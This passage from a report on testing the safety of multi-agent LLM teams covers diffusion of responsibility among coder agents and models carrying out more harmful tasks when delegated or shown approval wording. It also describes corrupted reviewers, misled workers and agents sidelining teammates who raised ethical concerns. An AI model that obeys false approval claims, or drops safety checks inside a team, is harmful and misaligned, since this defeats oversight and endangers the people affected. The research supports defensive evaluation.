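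Group chat helped in the sepsis task with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and its average gain could be due to chance. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried having dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager approve each piece of work. None of these reliably brought the team back to the level of a single agent, even when the reviewers had explicit instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

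Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task either, although they too had instructions to fix problems in any module. Social psychologists call this pattern *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people in a group are less likely to act when others could. To look for it among the agents, the researchers had a model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen that it missed sepsis patients, and tried to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the team and 76% of the safety lead's.

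These behaviours account for only 6% of the document's gain. The document apparently works instead by making coders more cautious within their own modules, which would explain why it and the lead worked best together. The researchers assigned the team designs at random, so the designs caused the differences in safety scores. The explanation in terms of responsibility is less certain because the behaviours were not randomly assigned.

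The news results are a reason not to rely on a safety lead alone. In that task, the lead raised scores by an average of 1.5 points, which is less than one article in a list of 50, and the three behaviours explain little of any team's score. Agents in the basic team noticed a harmful outcome in about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs. The lead also had no benefit with Opus 4.1 in the sepsis task. All five models came from Anthropic, and teams of other models may respond differently.

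In these tasks, a higher safety score comes with a higher cost. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at four times the permitted cost. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aimed to restore the balance between safety and cost that a single agent would choose, rather than maximize the safety score.

### Why a model's own score can mislead

Gemini complied with 8.9% of plain harmful requests sent to it directly, the lowest rate of the four executors. When the same requests went through a planner and arrived with approval wording, Gemini's rate was 37.8%, while Claude's fell from 17.8% to 1.1%. Someone choosing the executor by its score on direct requests would have picked Gemini and ended up with a much less safe pipeline than with Claude.

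In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found larger reversals with stronger models. They gave 49 harmful tasks to each of six models, first alone and then as a pair in which one copy could delegate the task to the other. The table shows how often the model or pair carried out the task in full.

| Model | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |
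| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |

Qwen had the best score alone but the second worst in a pair. Part of the change may come from pressure rather than delegation, because the delegating copy's instructions also stressed a deadline or high stakes. Without those instructions, DeepSeek's rate in a pair fell from 77.6% to 46.9%, still well above its rate alone.

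The researchers also warned the delegating copy that it would answer for anything the other copy did. Full execution fell from 38 of the 49 tasks to 11 with DeepSeek, but rose from 18 to 26 with GPT-5. The rise could be chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped GPT-5. An operator can't assume that a warning that made one team safer will do the same for another.

Results from one team task may not carry over to another. The largest and smallest drops in safety from a single agent to a team both occurred with Mythos Preview, at 59 points in the sepsis task and 3 points in the news task.

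### Testing messages, permissions and assignments

Testing an agent by removing it takes away its model, instructions, permissions, place in the sequence and messages together. Deleting the safety lead from the sepsis team would remove a coder, its module and the responsibility for safety at once. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the same nine agents with and without the safety lead assignment, so the 26-point gain came from the assignment rather than from an especially careful coder. Another coder running on the same model would probably produce a similar result in that role.

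Permissions need the same treatment. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) found that the independent policy check mentioned earlier stopped every unauthorised action, even after they had completely corrupted the pipeline's reviewing agent. Access to evidence can matter just as much. Wang and Mannby simulated chains in which an attacker misled a worker, which reported to a stronger model that gave the final answer. Five stronger models gave the wrong answer in 95% to 98% of cases when they saw only the report. When they could also read the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases, although the workers were still misled. Scoring the final model alone would not have shown that its reliability depended on access to the original record.

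Usage counts can also mislead when agents leave a teammate out of their messages. In the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, and their teammates ignored them and then left them out of later emails. In a log, such an agent would look like a minor contributor, but its activity would be low because it had objected.

Testing these parts is fairly simple because most are lines of text or settings. Staff can keep every model the same, change one sentence, permission or assignment, and rerun the same requests. They can test positions by putting one deliberately weak model in each position in turn, which takes four extra versions for a team of four. Sensible starting points are any assurance about earlier work, any agent that alone sees the original evidence, and any responsibility that belongs to everyone or to no one.

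Otherwise, a team may blame or dismiss the wrong part. Suppose someone edits the invented company's planner so that it writes in its notes that the legal department has approved each draft. The checker still runs on the same 20 requests, but the note makes it let more drafts through, and unsafe answers rise from 1 to 9 per 1,000 requests. Without the checker, the figure is still 13, so its measured contribution has fallen from 12 prevented answers to 4. That is below the limit of five suggested earlier, so the checker would no longer qualify for protection, even though its model, instructions and number of calls are unchanged. If the team deleted the sentence about legal approval from the planner's notes, the checker would again prevent the other 8.
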